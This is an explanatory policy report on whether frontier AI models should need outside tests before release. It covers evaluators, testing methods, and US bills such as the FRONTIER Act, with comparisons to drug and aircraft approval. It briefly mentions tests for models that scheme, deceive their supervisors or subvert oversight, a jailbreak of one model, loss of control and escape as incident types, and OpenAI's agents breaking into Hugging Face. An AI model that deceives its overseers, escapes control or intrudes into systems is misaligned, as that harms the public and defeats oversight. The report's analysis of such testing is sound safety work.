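# Should frontier AI models have to pass outside tests before release?

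## What testing by outsiders before release means, and who does it today

Frontier models are the most capable general-purpose AI models, which run products such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. A handful of companies build them and mostly decide for themselves when to release them. A model that writes good software and explains chemistry well may also help someone break into a network or make a biological weapon, and legislators in the United States and Europe have argued since 2023 over how much of that decision to leave to the companies. One proposal is external pre-deployment testing, in which people who do not work for the developer examine a model before its release. Several developers already invite such tests, but people disagree about whether the law should require them and whether a bad result should be able to stop a release.

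### From training to release

Training begins with a long run on a large cluster of chips, which adjusts billions or trillions of numbers, called weights, until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model and change it. In a shorter second stage, engineers teach the model to follow instructions, use tools and refuse certain requests. They save copies, called checkpoints, throughout training, and these can differ a good deal. An early checkpoint may answer questions that the finished version refuses, so a test result for one version may not hold for another. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit concerned with risks from AI, OpenAI reported that outside testers of its o3 model had received early checkpoints as well as the final candidates for launch.

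A company's staff usually work with a model before the public sees it, using it to write code and run experiments. This internal deployment can last for months, and it carries its own risks because the model may be working inside the company's systems with few people watching. The nonprofit evaluator METR examined this stage in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, for which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, whether or not a launch was near.

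Release is often gradual too. In April 2026 Anthropic announced that its Claude Mythos Preview could exploit flaws in major operating systems without human direction. According to *U.S. to Evaluate Upcoming Models*, an article in AI educator Andrew Ng's newsletter, the company had not given the general public access but had shared the model with 50 organisations, which were using it to find and patch holes in their software. A company that offers a model only through its own servers can later withdraw it or tighten its controls, but a developer cannot take back an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download. Developers usually accompany a major release with a system card, a report on the model's tests, risks and safeguards.

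### What the testers examine

Some tests measure capability, meaning what the model can do without restrictions. Others measure the safeguards: refusals, filters on questions and answers, and checks on account holders. Testers try to get forbidden answers and record how much effort it takes. A third kind of test examines behaviour. Testers give the model a goal and some freedom of action, and watch whether it deceives its supervisors or sabotages their work.

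The outside assessments OpenAI arranged for GPT-5 covered capabilities (wet-lab planning and offensive hacking) and behaviours (scheming, deception and the subversion of oversight). They also covered how long the model can work on its own. METR usually measures this with a "time horizon", the length of task a model completes about half the time, counted in the hours a skilled person would need.

These results can be good for one risk and bad for another. One model may have detailed information about pathogens but reliably refuse to share it, while another may be useless in a laboratory but give deceptive answers to the people who supervise it. Testing therefore doesn't produce a single overall score. To "pass" means to stay within limits set beforehand. At present the developer usually sets them in its safety framework, a published document that describes which risks the company tests for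 and what it does when a model reaches a limit.

### One evaluation from start to finish

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. The hacking example below follows a typical procedure, but its numbers are illustrative.

The testers start with a possible harm, in this case a criminal of modest skill breaking into a company's network, and list the steps where that person would get stuck: finding a flaw in a piece of software, writing code that exploits it, and moving from the first machine to more valuable ones. They then build 40 practice targets around those steps. Each is a small network of virtual machines with no connection to the internet, at least one planted weakness, and a "flag", a string of characters that only a successful intruder can read. Human specialists also attempt the tasks, and the testers use their times (from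 twenty minutes to two days, say) to rate the difficulty.

Next the testers need the model. They often ask for a version with reduced safeguards, because they learn very little about a model's hacking skill if it refuses to hack. They give it a command line, the usual software tools, clear instructions and plenty of computing time. Practitioners call this elicitation, and doing it poorly can make a dangerous model look harmless. Ten attempts at each of the 40 tasks produce 400 runs to score.

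A flag is either right or wrong, but someone still has to read the logs, because the model may have found a shortcut that no real network would offer, or failed only because a virtual machine crashed. The number of attempts also affects the result. If a model solves a task with probability *p* on each independent try, the chance that it succeeds at least once in *k* tries is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*, which is about 65% for *p* = 0.1 and *k* = 10. A model with a 20% chance of success on each try will still fail all ten attempts about 11% of the time, so ten failures don't prove that it can't do the task. An attacker who can make 300 tries needs a success rate of only 1% per try to have about a 95% chance of getting in.

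Suppose the model solves 31 of the 40 tasks, including two that took the specialists more than a day. Its predecessor solved 18. The testers report these results and their doubts about them, and the developer compares the results with the limit in its safety framework. If the model has crossed the limit, the framework may require stronger safeguards before release, and those safeguards are then tested too. Under today's voluntary arrangements, the company decides whether to release the model after outsiders supply their evidence.

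### Who tests now

Developers do much of the testing themselves, some more thoroughly than others. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites the Future of Life Institute's 2025 index, in which three of seven firms reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as biological or cyber terrorism.

In the US government, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a unit of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), does this work. It began as the US AI Safety Institute, and under that name it reached its first agreements, with OpenAI and Anthropic, in August 2024. The companies agreed to give it access to major new models before and after their public release, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Signs Agreements Regarding AI Safety Research*. The agreements were memoranda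 of understanding, which are not legally binding, as Jackson (2024) noted in *OpenAI and Anthropic Sign Deals With U.S. AI Safety Institute*.

On 5 May 2026 CAISI added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, having renegotiated its two older ones. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* gives the fullest public description of what the five agreements allow. CAISI may evaluate models before and after release and do research with the companies. Developers often provide versions with reduced safeguards or none. Staff from other agencies may take part through the TRAINS task force, and some testing can happen in classified settings. By that date CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some on models that were still unreleased.

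NIST says the agreements are meant to share information, prompt "voluntary product improvements" and keep the government informed of what AI can do. It mentions no power to hold a model back, and the administration has not published the agreements' terms. A June 2026 executive order added a voluntary framework for giving the government early access to models. In August the White House settled the details of its tests of models' hacking ability, according to Rozen (2026), *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported in September that the White House had still not released the framework.

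Britain's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that grew out of the 2023 AI safety summit, tests the most advanced models for their capabilities and for the risk of misuse. It too depends on the developers' consent, and its access can also depend on the US government. In September 2026 it emerged that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to keep their newest models from the British testers until American testers had finished, according to Politico reporting cited in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026). The administration dropped the request within weeks, according to a Telegraph report carried in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). Britain's AI minister then confirmed that the institute would keep its early access (Stan, 2026, *UK to keep testing OpenAI and Anthropic models before release*).

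Private evaluators make up the rest of the field. Apollo Research specialises in how models behave. For the system card of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, in July 2026, it tested the model for strategic deception, scheming and sabotage, and compared it with recent OpenAI models and pre-release checkpoints. In its survey answer, OpenAI also named METR and the security firm Pattern Labs. Anthropic works with the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, and since October 2026 it has given a METR team access much like an employee's, as it explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). That arrangement extends well beyond release decisions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's own research.

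### Testing a model and auditing a company

Some outside checks examine the company rather than the model. In a compliance audit, an outsider checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, including whether it ran the evaluations it promised, kept the records and had the right people sign off. An auditor can do all this without using the model. A company could pass such an audit and still release a dangerous model, for example because its framework is weak, and testing the model could reveal the danger.

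Some work falls in between. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report that set out the company's argument about the risk of catastrophe from models that automate research. METR's task was to judge whether that argument was sound.

Public announcements tend to blur the difference. On 29 September 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed a voluntary White House accord on AI safety (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord*). Anthropic's summary of the pledge refers to independent external "auditors or evaluators", which seems to allow either kind of check. In early December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year. Stan (2026), who lists SpaceX instead of xAI, reports in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that they set no deadline for the auditor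 to finish.

### Four choices that separate the proposals

Any rule on testing has to specify who does it. The tester could be the developer, a government office, or a private body, which may be a nonprofit or may be paid by the company whose model it tests.

A testing requirement also has to specify when the tests happen. Before release is the obvious time, but a law could also require tests before internal deployment or on a fixed schedule, as in METR's pilot of early 2026. Apollo Research has called for outside assessment of training runs. A later test covers a version closer to the one people will use, but by then the company's own staff will have been using the model for longer.

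Most laws and bills decide which developers to cover with a compute threshold, a minimum number of arithmetic operations used in training, and some add a test of the company's revenue or spending. California's S.B. 53, a 2025 law on transparency, reserves its main duties for developers with a model above 10^26 operations and at least $500 million in annual revenue. The European Union's AI Act puts its heaviest duties on models from 10^25 operations, and lets its AI Office designate smaller models for the same duties. CSIS, using estimates by the research group Epoch AI from May 2026, counted three models above 10^26 and around fifteen more between the two thresholds. Developers often keep their training compute secret, so the real numbers may be larger.

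Finally, testing rules can differ in what happens after a bad result. The mildest consequence is publication, which lets customers, journalists and courts draw their own conclusions. A rule could instead require a confidential report to a government office, or a delay while the developer fixes the problem. The strongest consequence is a release veto, the legal power to stop a release or have a model withdrawn because of its test results. Licensing can also block a release, because a developer may not release the model, or in some versions train it, without a permit.

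Four broad positions combine these choices in different ways. Individual bills often mix them.

| Position | Who tests | When | Which developers | After a bad result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government approval | A government body, or testers it accepts | Before release; in some versions before training | Those above a compute threshold | Release veto |
| Required independent review without a veto | Outside reviewers, often at the developer's expense | Before release or at set intervals | The largest, by compute and often revenue | A report to government, the public or both; the developer decides on release |
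| Publication of developers' own tests | The developer | By the time of release | The largest, by compute and often revenue | Publication; the developer decides on release |
| Voluntary testing | Whoever the developer agrees to admit | Whenever the two sides agree | Those that sign up | Whatever the agreement provides; the developer decides on release |

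## The case for government approval before release

Government approval is the only one of the four positions that would take the final decision on release away from the developer. Its supporters come from both ends of American politics. Steve Bannon and 60 others, including around three dozen church leaders, asked President Trump to have the government vet potentially dangerous systems before release, according to WCBM's *Trump allies push for government testing, approval of ‘potentially dangerous’ AI systems*. In December 2026 Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced a bill that would require such approval.

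### Why supporters want a veto

Most product law deals with harm after it happens. If a faulty heater burns down a house, a court makes the company that sold it pay. Supporters of approval think this approach fails when the harm is very large or permanent. Nobody can recall a pathogen that has begun to spread, or model weights that strangers have downloaded. The threat of damages is also too weak a deterrent when the harm could exceed what the company owns, because the company can't pay more than that. Suppose, for illustration, that a company worth $500 billion is considering a release with a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected harm is $10 billion, but the company's expected loss is only $500 million. A release that earns $3 billion is then good for its shareholders, even though the expected harm to others is larger than the gain. Economists call this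 the judgment-proof problem, and it is a standard argument for controlling dangerous activities in advance.

The people at risk also have little say. A hospital may lose its records to a criminal who used an AI model, even if it never bought anything from the developer. Paying customers can't tell from a chat window whether a model could help design a weapon. In a September 2026 letter to Senate leaders, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, joined Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and others in arguing that lawmakers also lack this kind of information. They wrote that the companies "cannot be trusted with setting the rules that protect public safety". The groups asked for binding government standards and mandatory independent evaluation, but didn't explicitly ask for the power to block a release.

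Supporters distrust the companies' incentives as well as their openness. A developer that holds a model back for two months to fix a fault may lose customers to one that doesn't. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) cites social media, where Congress left the companies to regulate themselves, as a warning. A rule that binds every developer removes the competitive disadvantage of caution, at least among companies subject to American law. *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (Rozen, 2026) reported that in September the leaders of some of the industry's largest companies called for slower development. This may mean they want to slow down but don't expect to manage it alone.

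Government approval before release has precedents in other industries. In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) says that the United States vets cars, medicines and nuclear energy before they reach the public. Under voluntary testing, an AI company can withdraw at any time, which Sexton calls "a possibility we would never tolerate for other sectors with potential safety threats". Medicines, reactors and aircraft support the argument, but cars don't, at least for crash safety. American carmakers certify their own vehicles against federal standards, and the regulator tests some of them afterwards and can order a recall.

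Supporters also argue that the federal government already decides on releases, but without a statute. On 12 June 2026 it issued an export control directive that in effect suspended access to Anthropic's Fable 5 worldwide. By Sexton's account, another company had found a jailbreak, a way round the model's safeguards, and alerted officials who had taken no part in earlier evaluations. The government responded very differently to OpenAI's GPT-5.5, which had similar capabilities. It later lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 without explaining what had changed. That summer OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, and on 8 July Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, regards this as government approval in practice. On this view, a statute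 would add little to the government's power but would require officials to apply one standard to everyone and give their reasons.

### From the 2023 hearing to the first bill

The idea reached Congress on 16 May 2023, at a hearing of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee led by the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley. OpenAI's Sam Altman suggested an agency that would license the most capable models. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the industry, wanted a safety review like the Food and Drug Administration's (FDA) before wide deployment, and an agency that could recall models afterwards. Christina Montgomery of IBM disagreed with both and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI.

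Two months later Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023), some of whom worked at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, gave the proposal a theoretical basis in *Frontier AI Regulation*. They started from three difficulties: dangerous capabilities can appear without warning, developers struggle to prevent misuse of a model once people have it, and capabilities spread quickly through copying, theft and open release. They concluded that a regulator would need safety standards, a way to see what companies are building, and some means of enforcement. They discussed licensing as one way to enforce the standards but left open whether to require it.

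In September 2023 Blumenthal and Hawley published a framework for legislation under which an independent oversight body would license companies that build sophisticated general-purpose models or AI for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a company would have to maintain programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and incident reporting. These conditions focused more on a company's practices than on its models' test results.

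Proposals in 2024 came closer to judging the model itself. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, objected that companies could lawfully deploy any model "regardless of the danger it creates for public safety". It drafted a bill under which independent auditors would certify a model's safeguards and a new Frontier AI Administration would review the audits before issuing a deployment permit. Future of Life Institute's *Vision into Action Senate AI Roadmap* put the burden of proof on the developer and would have let government or government-accredited auditors prohibit a release. Office of Sen. Jack Reed's *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks* described a looser proposal from four senators, under which an agency or a coordinating body would oversee safeguards against biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear risks for only the largest models.

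### How drug approval works, and which steps carry over

A drug maker begins with laboratory and animal studies, then applies to the FDA to test the drug on people. The agency has 30 days to block the trials. Phase 1 trials usually involve fewer than a hundred volunteers and are meant to find a safe dose. Phase 2 trials test for an effect in up to several hundred patients, and phase 3 trials compare the drug with a placebo or an existing treatment in a few hundred to a few thousand. The company pays for the trials and submits the data to FDA reviewers, who take about ten months to examine an ordinary application and six for a priority one. They assess whether the drug is safe for its stated use and whether "substantial evidence" shows that it works. If the company hasn't shown this, the FDA refuses approval, and the company can run more trials. After approval, the company must report side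 effects, and the agency can withdraw the drug.

A 1938 law, passed after a poisonous medicine killed more than a hundred people, required drug companies to submit evidence of safety, but a drug could go on sale automatically if the FDA didn't object in time. In 1962 Congress began requiring the FDA's approval before a drug could be sold, along with proof that the drug works. An AI law would also have to specify whether a developer may release its model or has to wait when a review overruns its deadline.

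The burden of proof and the power to refuse would carry over to AI without much trouble, but staged trials would carry over only in part. Sexton wants trusted defenders of critical infrastructure to get new models first, and widening access this way resembles the phases of a drug trial. But a drug trial estimates how often ordinary patients suffer side effects. If none of *n* patients has a certain reaction, its true rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence, or about one in a thousand for 3,000 patients. Much of the fear about AI models concerns a few people trying to do harm, and testing a model with a thousand well-behaved users would reveal little about what those people could do with it.

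The larger difficulty is that a drug stays the same molecule for decades, while a developer may change a model every month. A ten-month review could outlast the model's time on the market. The FDA requires prior approval for a major change in how a company makes a drug, but only 30 days' notice for many moderate changes and a listing in an annual report for minor ones. For medical devices that contain AI, it can approve a plan for future updates in advance, including the tests each update has to pass. An agency approving frontier models could copy this, with a full review for each new training run and a short set of repeat tests for each update. It would still have to decide which changes are major, which is difficult because a new tool or more time to work on a task can make a model more dangerous without changing its weights.

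In *An FDA for AI?* (2024), Carson Ezell and Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist who has written at length about the FDA, examine whether AI could be regulated the way the FDA regulates drugs. They define approval regulation as government licensing that depends on a required minimum of experiments, and they think a simple version would suit frontier AI badly. It is hard to define the regulated product, and nobody can put reliable probabilities on the harms. The risks can also spread from person to person, whereas a bad pill mainly hurts the person who takes it. Several companies may share the work of building, adapting and deploying one model, which leaves no single applicant to answer for it. Carpenter and Ezell don't rule approval out, but they recommend that governments first learn from other kinds of AI regulation and from better testing methods.

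### The aircraft comparison

An aircraft maker applies to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) for a type certificate, which covers the design. The two sides agree at the start which rules apply and how the company will show that it meets each one, whether by analysis, ground test or flight test. If a design has a new feature that the rules don't cover, the FAA writes special conditions for it. The maker has to show that a failure likely to destroy a large airliner is "extremely improbable", which the FAA takes to mean a chance of about one in a billion per flight hour. Certifying a new type of aircraft usually takes five to nine years.

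Agreeing early on the evidence and setting special conditions for new features would both suit frontier models, but the one-in-a-billion figure wouldn't, because it relies on long experience of how parts fail. The Boeing 737 MAX shows how approving updates can go wrong. The FAA approved it as an amendment to a design first certified in the 1960s, and left much of the checking to Boeing employees acting on its behalf. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019, in which new flight-control software played a central part, killed 346 people. An AI regulator would run the same risk if it approved new models as variants of old ones with little scrutiny, or relied on the developer's staff because it had too few of its own.

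### The current designs

Hawley and Blumenthal introduced the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* on 29 September 2025. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes its terms. The Energy Department, which already runs some of the world's most capable supercomputers, would have 90 days to start an evaluation programme for models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Developers would have to hand over code, training data, weights and design details on request. The department would test the models with attacks at least as strong as the expected jailbreaks, and arrange independent and blind assessments where it could. Developers could not deploy a covered model or release it openly without complying, and the penalty would be at least $1 million a day.

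The deployment ban is weaker than a veto because it applies only to developers that don't take part. A developer that handed everything over and received an alarming report could apparently still release its model. According to Chemical Facility Security News' *Review* (2025), the bill gives the department no power to regulate and no new money, although compulsory disclosure backed by fines amounts to regulation in practice. An approval standard would come later, if at all. Within 360 days the Energy Secretary would recommend a permanent system to Congress, including certification and licensing. The department would also draw up options, including nationalisation, in case testing pointed to superintelligence. The programme would end after seven years unless Congress renewed it. According to Biometric Update, the fine would probably hurt even the largest companies, but the minimum is $365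 million a year, which a company earning many billions could absorb.

Senate negotiators went further in September 2026, considering a plan that would let the government block the release of models it deemed unsafe, according to aides and a lobbyist cited in Rozen (2026), *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks*. Companies could challenge the decision in federal court. They would have a "duty of care" to design their products with the aim of preventing catastrophic risks. The Commerce Secretary could ask a developer to prove that it was taking reasonable steps, and could send government auditors to test its products. Rozen couldn't establish what would count as reasonable. Maria Cantwell, the Commerce Committee's senior Democrat, wanted scientists at the national laboratories to do the testing. If the secretary had to ask for proof, a model might reach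 the market because nobody had asked, whereas a new drug stays off the market by default until the FDA approves it.

Stan (2026) noted in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that the negotiators had published no text. By the end of the month, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the talks had stopped and that no committee would act before the November election. Trump had already suggested that existing law was enough.

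Third Way's criteria, published in August, come closest to the FDA model. Any developer above a threshold of training volume and capability would need an independent evaluation of whether its model is safe to release, and a model that failed would stay off the market. Sexton would let either CAISI or an independent verification organisation (IVO) decide. An IVO is a private body that the government licenses and developers pay. Sexton sets no number of days for decisions to block or release a model, but asks that they be time-limited and reversible where possible. Evaluation would continue through development and after release. Sexton wants the framework to be open enough for the public to follow the reasoning, to draw on classified intelligence, and not to be so burdensome that it deters responsible competitors. Openness and the use of classified intelligence will often conflict. Sexton also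 thinks CAISI's $15 million budget is far too small and asks for at least $100 million a year.

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Threat Prevention Act*, which Hamza Chaudhry published on 4 December 2026, would require independent safety testing before anyone uses or deploys a dangerous system, so a developer couldn't use the system internally while waiting for the results. It would also ban the most dangerous systems outright. A developer could add better safeguards to win approval but not to escape the ban, so the ban's effect would depend mostly on how the Act defines the banned systems.

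Two bills from the same week would place the power to approve releases in the Commerce Department. Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released and would rely on IVOs for the evaluation (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026, *The strongest AI bills yet*). He introduced it on 3 December, according to a release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act, a House draft from two Democrats and a Republican, would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before internal or external deployment. Models would have to meet government standards, and the Commerce Secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Representative Sara Jacobs, one of the sponsors, defended the plan in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), saying, "No industry gets to police itself, and AI shouldn't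 be the exception".

### What would count as safe enough

All of these designs leave the hardest question to the approver, and critics doubt that an approver could answer it. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate*, argues for licensing private verifiers to develop the tests rather than simply funding CAISI to run them, because the tests don't exist yet.

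An approver could cap the probability of catastrophe at, say, one in a million per release, which would be a clear limit, but nobody could measure whether a model met it. Comparing a new model with those already on sale is easier, and would have made it harder to treat Fable 5 and GPT-5.5 so differently. But if each model may carry 10% more risk than the one before, the accepted risk after twenty releases is 6.7 times what it was at the start. The FDA's method of weighing benefits against risks requires a stated use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. Courts are familiar with a standard of reasonable care, like the one in the Senate draft, but it applies to the company's conduct, and a careful company can still build a dangerous model.

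Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* describes a more workable rule. Testers would first establish which dangerous capabilities a model has, and the developer would then need adequate safeguards against each one. For hacking or biological weapons, an approver could define "adequate" as, for example, withstanding a set number of hours of expert attack. Defining it would be much harder for a model that might deceive its own supervisors, because there is no outside attacker to imitate.

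Defenders reply that every approval body starts out relying on judgement. The FDA had been reviewing new drugs for 24 years before Congress required proof that they worked. Sexton calls a finding of safety "an assessment, not a scientific fact", so the decisions should be open to revision. Defenders can also point out that somebody already decides what is safe enough, whether the developer in its safety framework or an official acting on a phone call. And wrongly releasing a model is a worse error than wrongly refusing one, because a release may be permanent, while a refused model can go on sale a few months later.

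This is a good answer to the claim that approval is impossible without a precise standard, but a weaker defence of giving an official a vague standard. The official could then refuse a model for reasons unrelated to safety, and Sexton concedes that a future administration might. The SAFE AI Act's timing makes this worse. Hashim and colleagues report that the Commerce Secretary would get emergency powers to halt models almost immediately, while most of the bill's other measures would not take effect for 18 months, so the first refusals could well come before any standards existed.

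## The case for required independent review without a release veto

People who favour required independent review argue that a vague standard does less harm if no official has to apply it to every release. They would make the largest developers let outsiders examine their models and safety practices and report to the government. Developers would still decide when to release their models, and officials could intervene only in an emergency.

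Supporters stop short of a veto because they think outside testing is useful mainly for the information it produces. Even without an approval system, a government that learns a model can help someone make a pathogen can press the company for stronger safeguards or warn laboratories that sell DNA. Requiring approval would let the government block a release, but it would also delay harmless models. If each review takes six weeks and one model in twenty has a serious fault, the other nineteen are delayed by a total of 114 weeks. Under required review without a veto, only the faulty model has to wait, provided that the reviewers find the fault in time.

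A veto also carries a political risk, because an official who must approve every release can ask for something in return each time. Sexton, who wants a veto, concedes that private reviewers could shield decisions from White House pressure. The Foundation for American Innovation, a right-leaning technology think tank, likes that the main House bill would have the Commerce Department license the reviewers and intervene only when a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. An op-ed in Fortune (2026) argues that requiring review by law would create a market for oversight, which hardly exists today.

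### How a verification organisation works

The most developed version of this idea is the IVO, the licensed private verifier that Sexton would also accept as a gatekeeper. Gillian Hadfield, a professor at Johns Hopkins University, developed it with colleagues at the organisation Fathom. In the Washington Examiner, Hadfield compares an IVO's work to an independent crash test, not an audit of whether a company kept its word. The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. House of Representatives, sets out the arrangement in detail.

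Under the proposal, a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would have 180 days to write rules for licensing verifiers. Each applicant would submit a plan describing its tests, how it will keep them up to date and who will do the work. The Under Secretary could license an applicant only after finding that it is independent of the AI industry and that its plan is adequate. Congress would set the goal, and verifiers would compete over how to test for it. Fathom's chief executive, Andrew Freedman, defends this approach by arguing that technology moves too fast for anyone to write perfect rules into law.

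The developer then chooses and pays a licensed verifier. On request, the developer must give the verifier unredacted records and access to its staff and systems. The developer can impose only narrow security rules to protect trade secrets, and the verifier's report must describe any material limit on its access.

The verifier judges the company's whole approach to catastrophic risk, including its safety framework, its monitoring and its response to the dangers it finds. This covers dangers from models that only the company's own staff use. The Act defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The definition covers only harm that a model contributes to by helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human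 oversight, or escaping control.

The company's precautions are acceptable if the model's expected benefits outweigh its expected catastrophic harm. This is roughly *B* > *pH*, where *B* is the expected benefit, *p* the probability of a catastrophe and *H* the harm it would do. The test is lenient for a very useful model. With expected benefits of $50 billion, a model could carry a 1% chance of a $1 trillion disaster and still pass, because the expected harm is only $10 billion. The test would also require a firm of security specialists and biologists to estimate what a general-purpose product is worth to the economy.

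The verifier reports at least every six months, to the Under Secretary and the company at the same time. The company has 14 days to explain how it will respond to any recommended fixes, and the verifier has seven more days to say whether that response is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company publishes a redacted copy. If an earlier favourable finding stops being true, perhaps because a model has gained a new ability, the verifier must file an extra report within seven days. If the verifier concludes that a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk, it can't stop the model itself but must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary within 72 hours.

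### The FRONTIER Act and the June draft

Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the Act as H.R. 9925 on 23 July 2026. It covers anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 operations, counting any later fine-tuning. These developers would have to publish a report on each new model by the time of release. They would also have to tell the government about critical safety incidents, such as stolen weights or loss of control of a model, within 72 hours.

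Duties increase with a developer's revenue and AI spending. A developer with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending over the previous three years must also register, publish a safety framework, follow it, and hire an outside auditor every year to check that it did. Neither the auditor nor the company may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee can't depend on the result. Only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and $10 billion in AI spending over three years, probably about five companies, must hire an IVO. The IVO judges whether the framework is good enough, while the auditor checks only whether the company followed it.

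Emergency orders could reach a developer of any size. The Commerce Secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order lasts up to 45 days and a final one 90, with renewals. The *Section-by-Section Summary* from Rep. Lori Trahan's office describes these orders as the only way any federal actor could restrict a frontier model on those grounds. That would limit improvised measures like the June directive against Fable 5, but perhaps not by much, because an administration could still cite another ground, such as ordinary export control.

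The emergency power would also take effect before the verification requirement meant to provide warnings. The Act doesn't delay the power, but it gives the largest developers a year to hire a verifier after the first suitable one is licensed. If the Under Secretary took all 180 days to write the licensing rules, no developer would need a verifier until about 18 months after the bill became law.

Obernolte and Trahan had released a much longer discussion draft on 4 June, the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed it within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). The July bill keeps the draft's oversight of frontier models but drops its whistleblower protections and its titles on the workforce, cybersecurity and research.

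| | June draft | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an IVO | Frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue | Those with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years |
| The IVO's task | Check compliance and judge whether precautions are adequate | Judge whether precautions are adequate; a separate auditor checks compliance |
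| Who licenses IVOs | CAISI | A new Under Secretary of Commerce |
| Federal money | $100 million a year authorised for three years | None authorised |
| Incident reports | Within 15 days | Within 72 hours |
| Imminent danger | The IVO tells the Attorney General, who can ask a court to block the model | The IVO tells the Commerce Secretary, who can issue an emergency order |
| Expiry | After three years | None |

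The last step in an emergency changed most. The draft would have required a prosecutor to persuade a judge before anything stopped, whereas under the Act the order comes before a judge reviews it.

The bill went to two House committees, Energy and Commerce and Science, on the day it was introduced, and LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) showed no further action in early September. Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat and a cosponsor, was pressing for a committee vote that month, according to Kelley's *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (2026). After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, he also wanted to add wording on containing models. None of the 11 AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor by 17 September, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). If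 Congress doesn't pass the Act before its term ends on 3 January 2027, the sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### An alarm three weeks before launch

Suppose one of the five largest developers plans to launch a model in 21 days. Its verifier approved the company's precautions four months ago. The verifier now attacks a late version of the model and finds a simple trick that gets past the filters and gets the model to produce instructions, unavailable in any public source, for making a virus more contagious. On day 0, it concludes that the launch would pose an imminent catastrophic risk. The deadlines in this example come from the Act.

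The risk from a launch three weeks away would probably count as imminent under the Act, even though the public doesn't have the model yet. The Act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one, and a catastrophic risk is a risk of mass harm, so the harm itself doesn't have to be close.

By day 3 the verifier must refer the matter to the Commerce Secretary. By day 7 it must also send its extra report to the Under Secretary and the company. The company then has until day 14 to say what it will fix, and the verifier has until day 21 to say whether that is adequate. The company has until day 28 to send its response and the verifier's opinion to the Under Secretary. If everyone uses the full time allowed, this correspondence ends a week after the launch.

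The outcome depends on the Secretary, who has no deadline and no duty to act. If the Secretary does nothing, the company can probably launch on day 21, because ignoring a verifier's advice is not in itself a violation. The main legal obstacle would be the company's own safety framework, which the Act requires it to follow. If the framework forbids such a release, the Attorney General can ask a court for an injunction. The public might never hear of the warning, because the duty to publish covers a verifier's regular reports but not its extra ones.

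Suppose instead that the Secretary acts. The Secretary must normally notify the company and give it a chance to fix the problem, and could hardly claim there was no time with 18 days left. The company offers a new filter. The Secretary thinks it too weak and on day 10 serves a provisional order, effective at once, that bars public release but allows internal use. The order must state what would end it, such as a filter that withstands 200 hours of expert attack. Congress receives a copy within three days, and the launch date passes.

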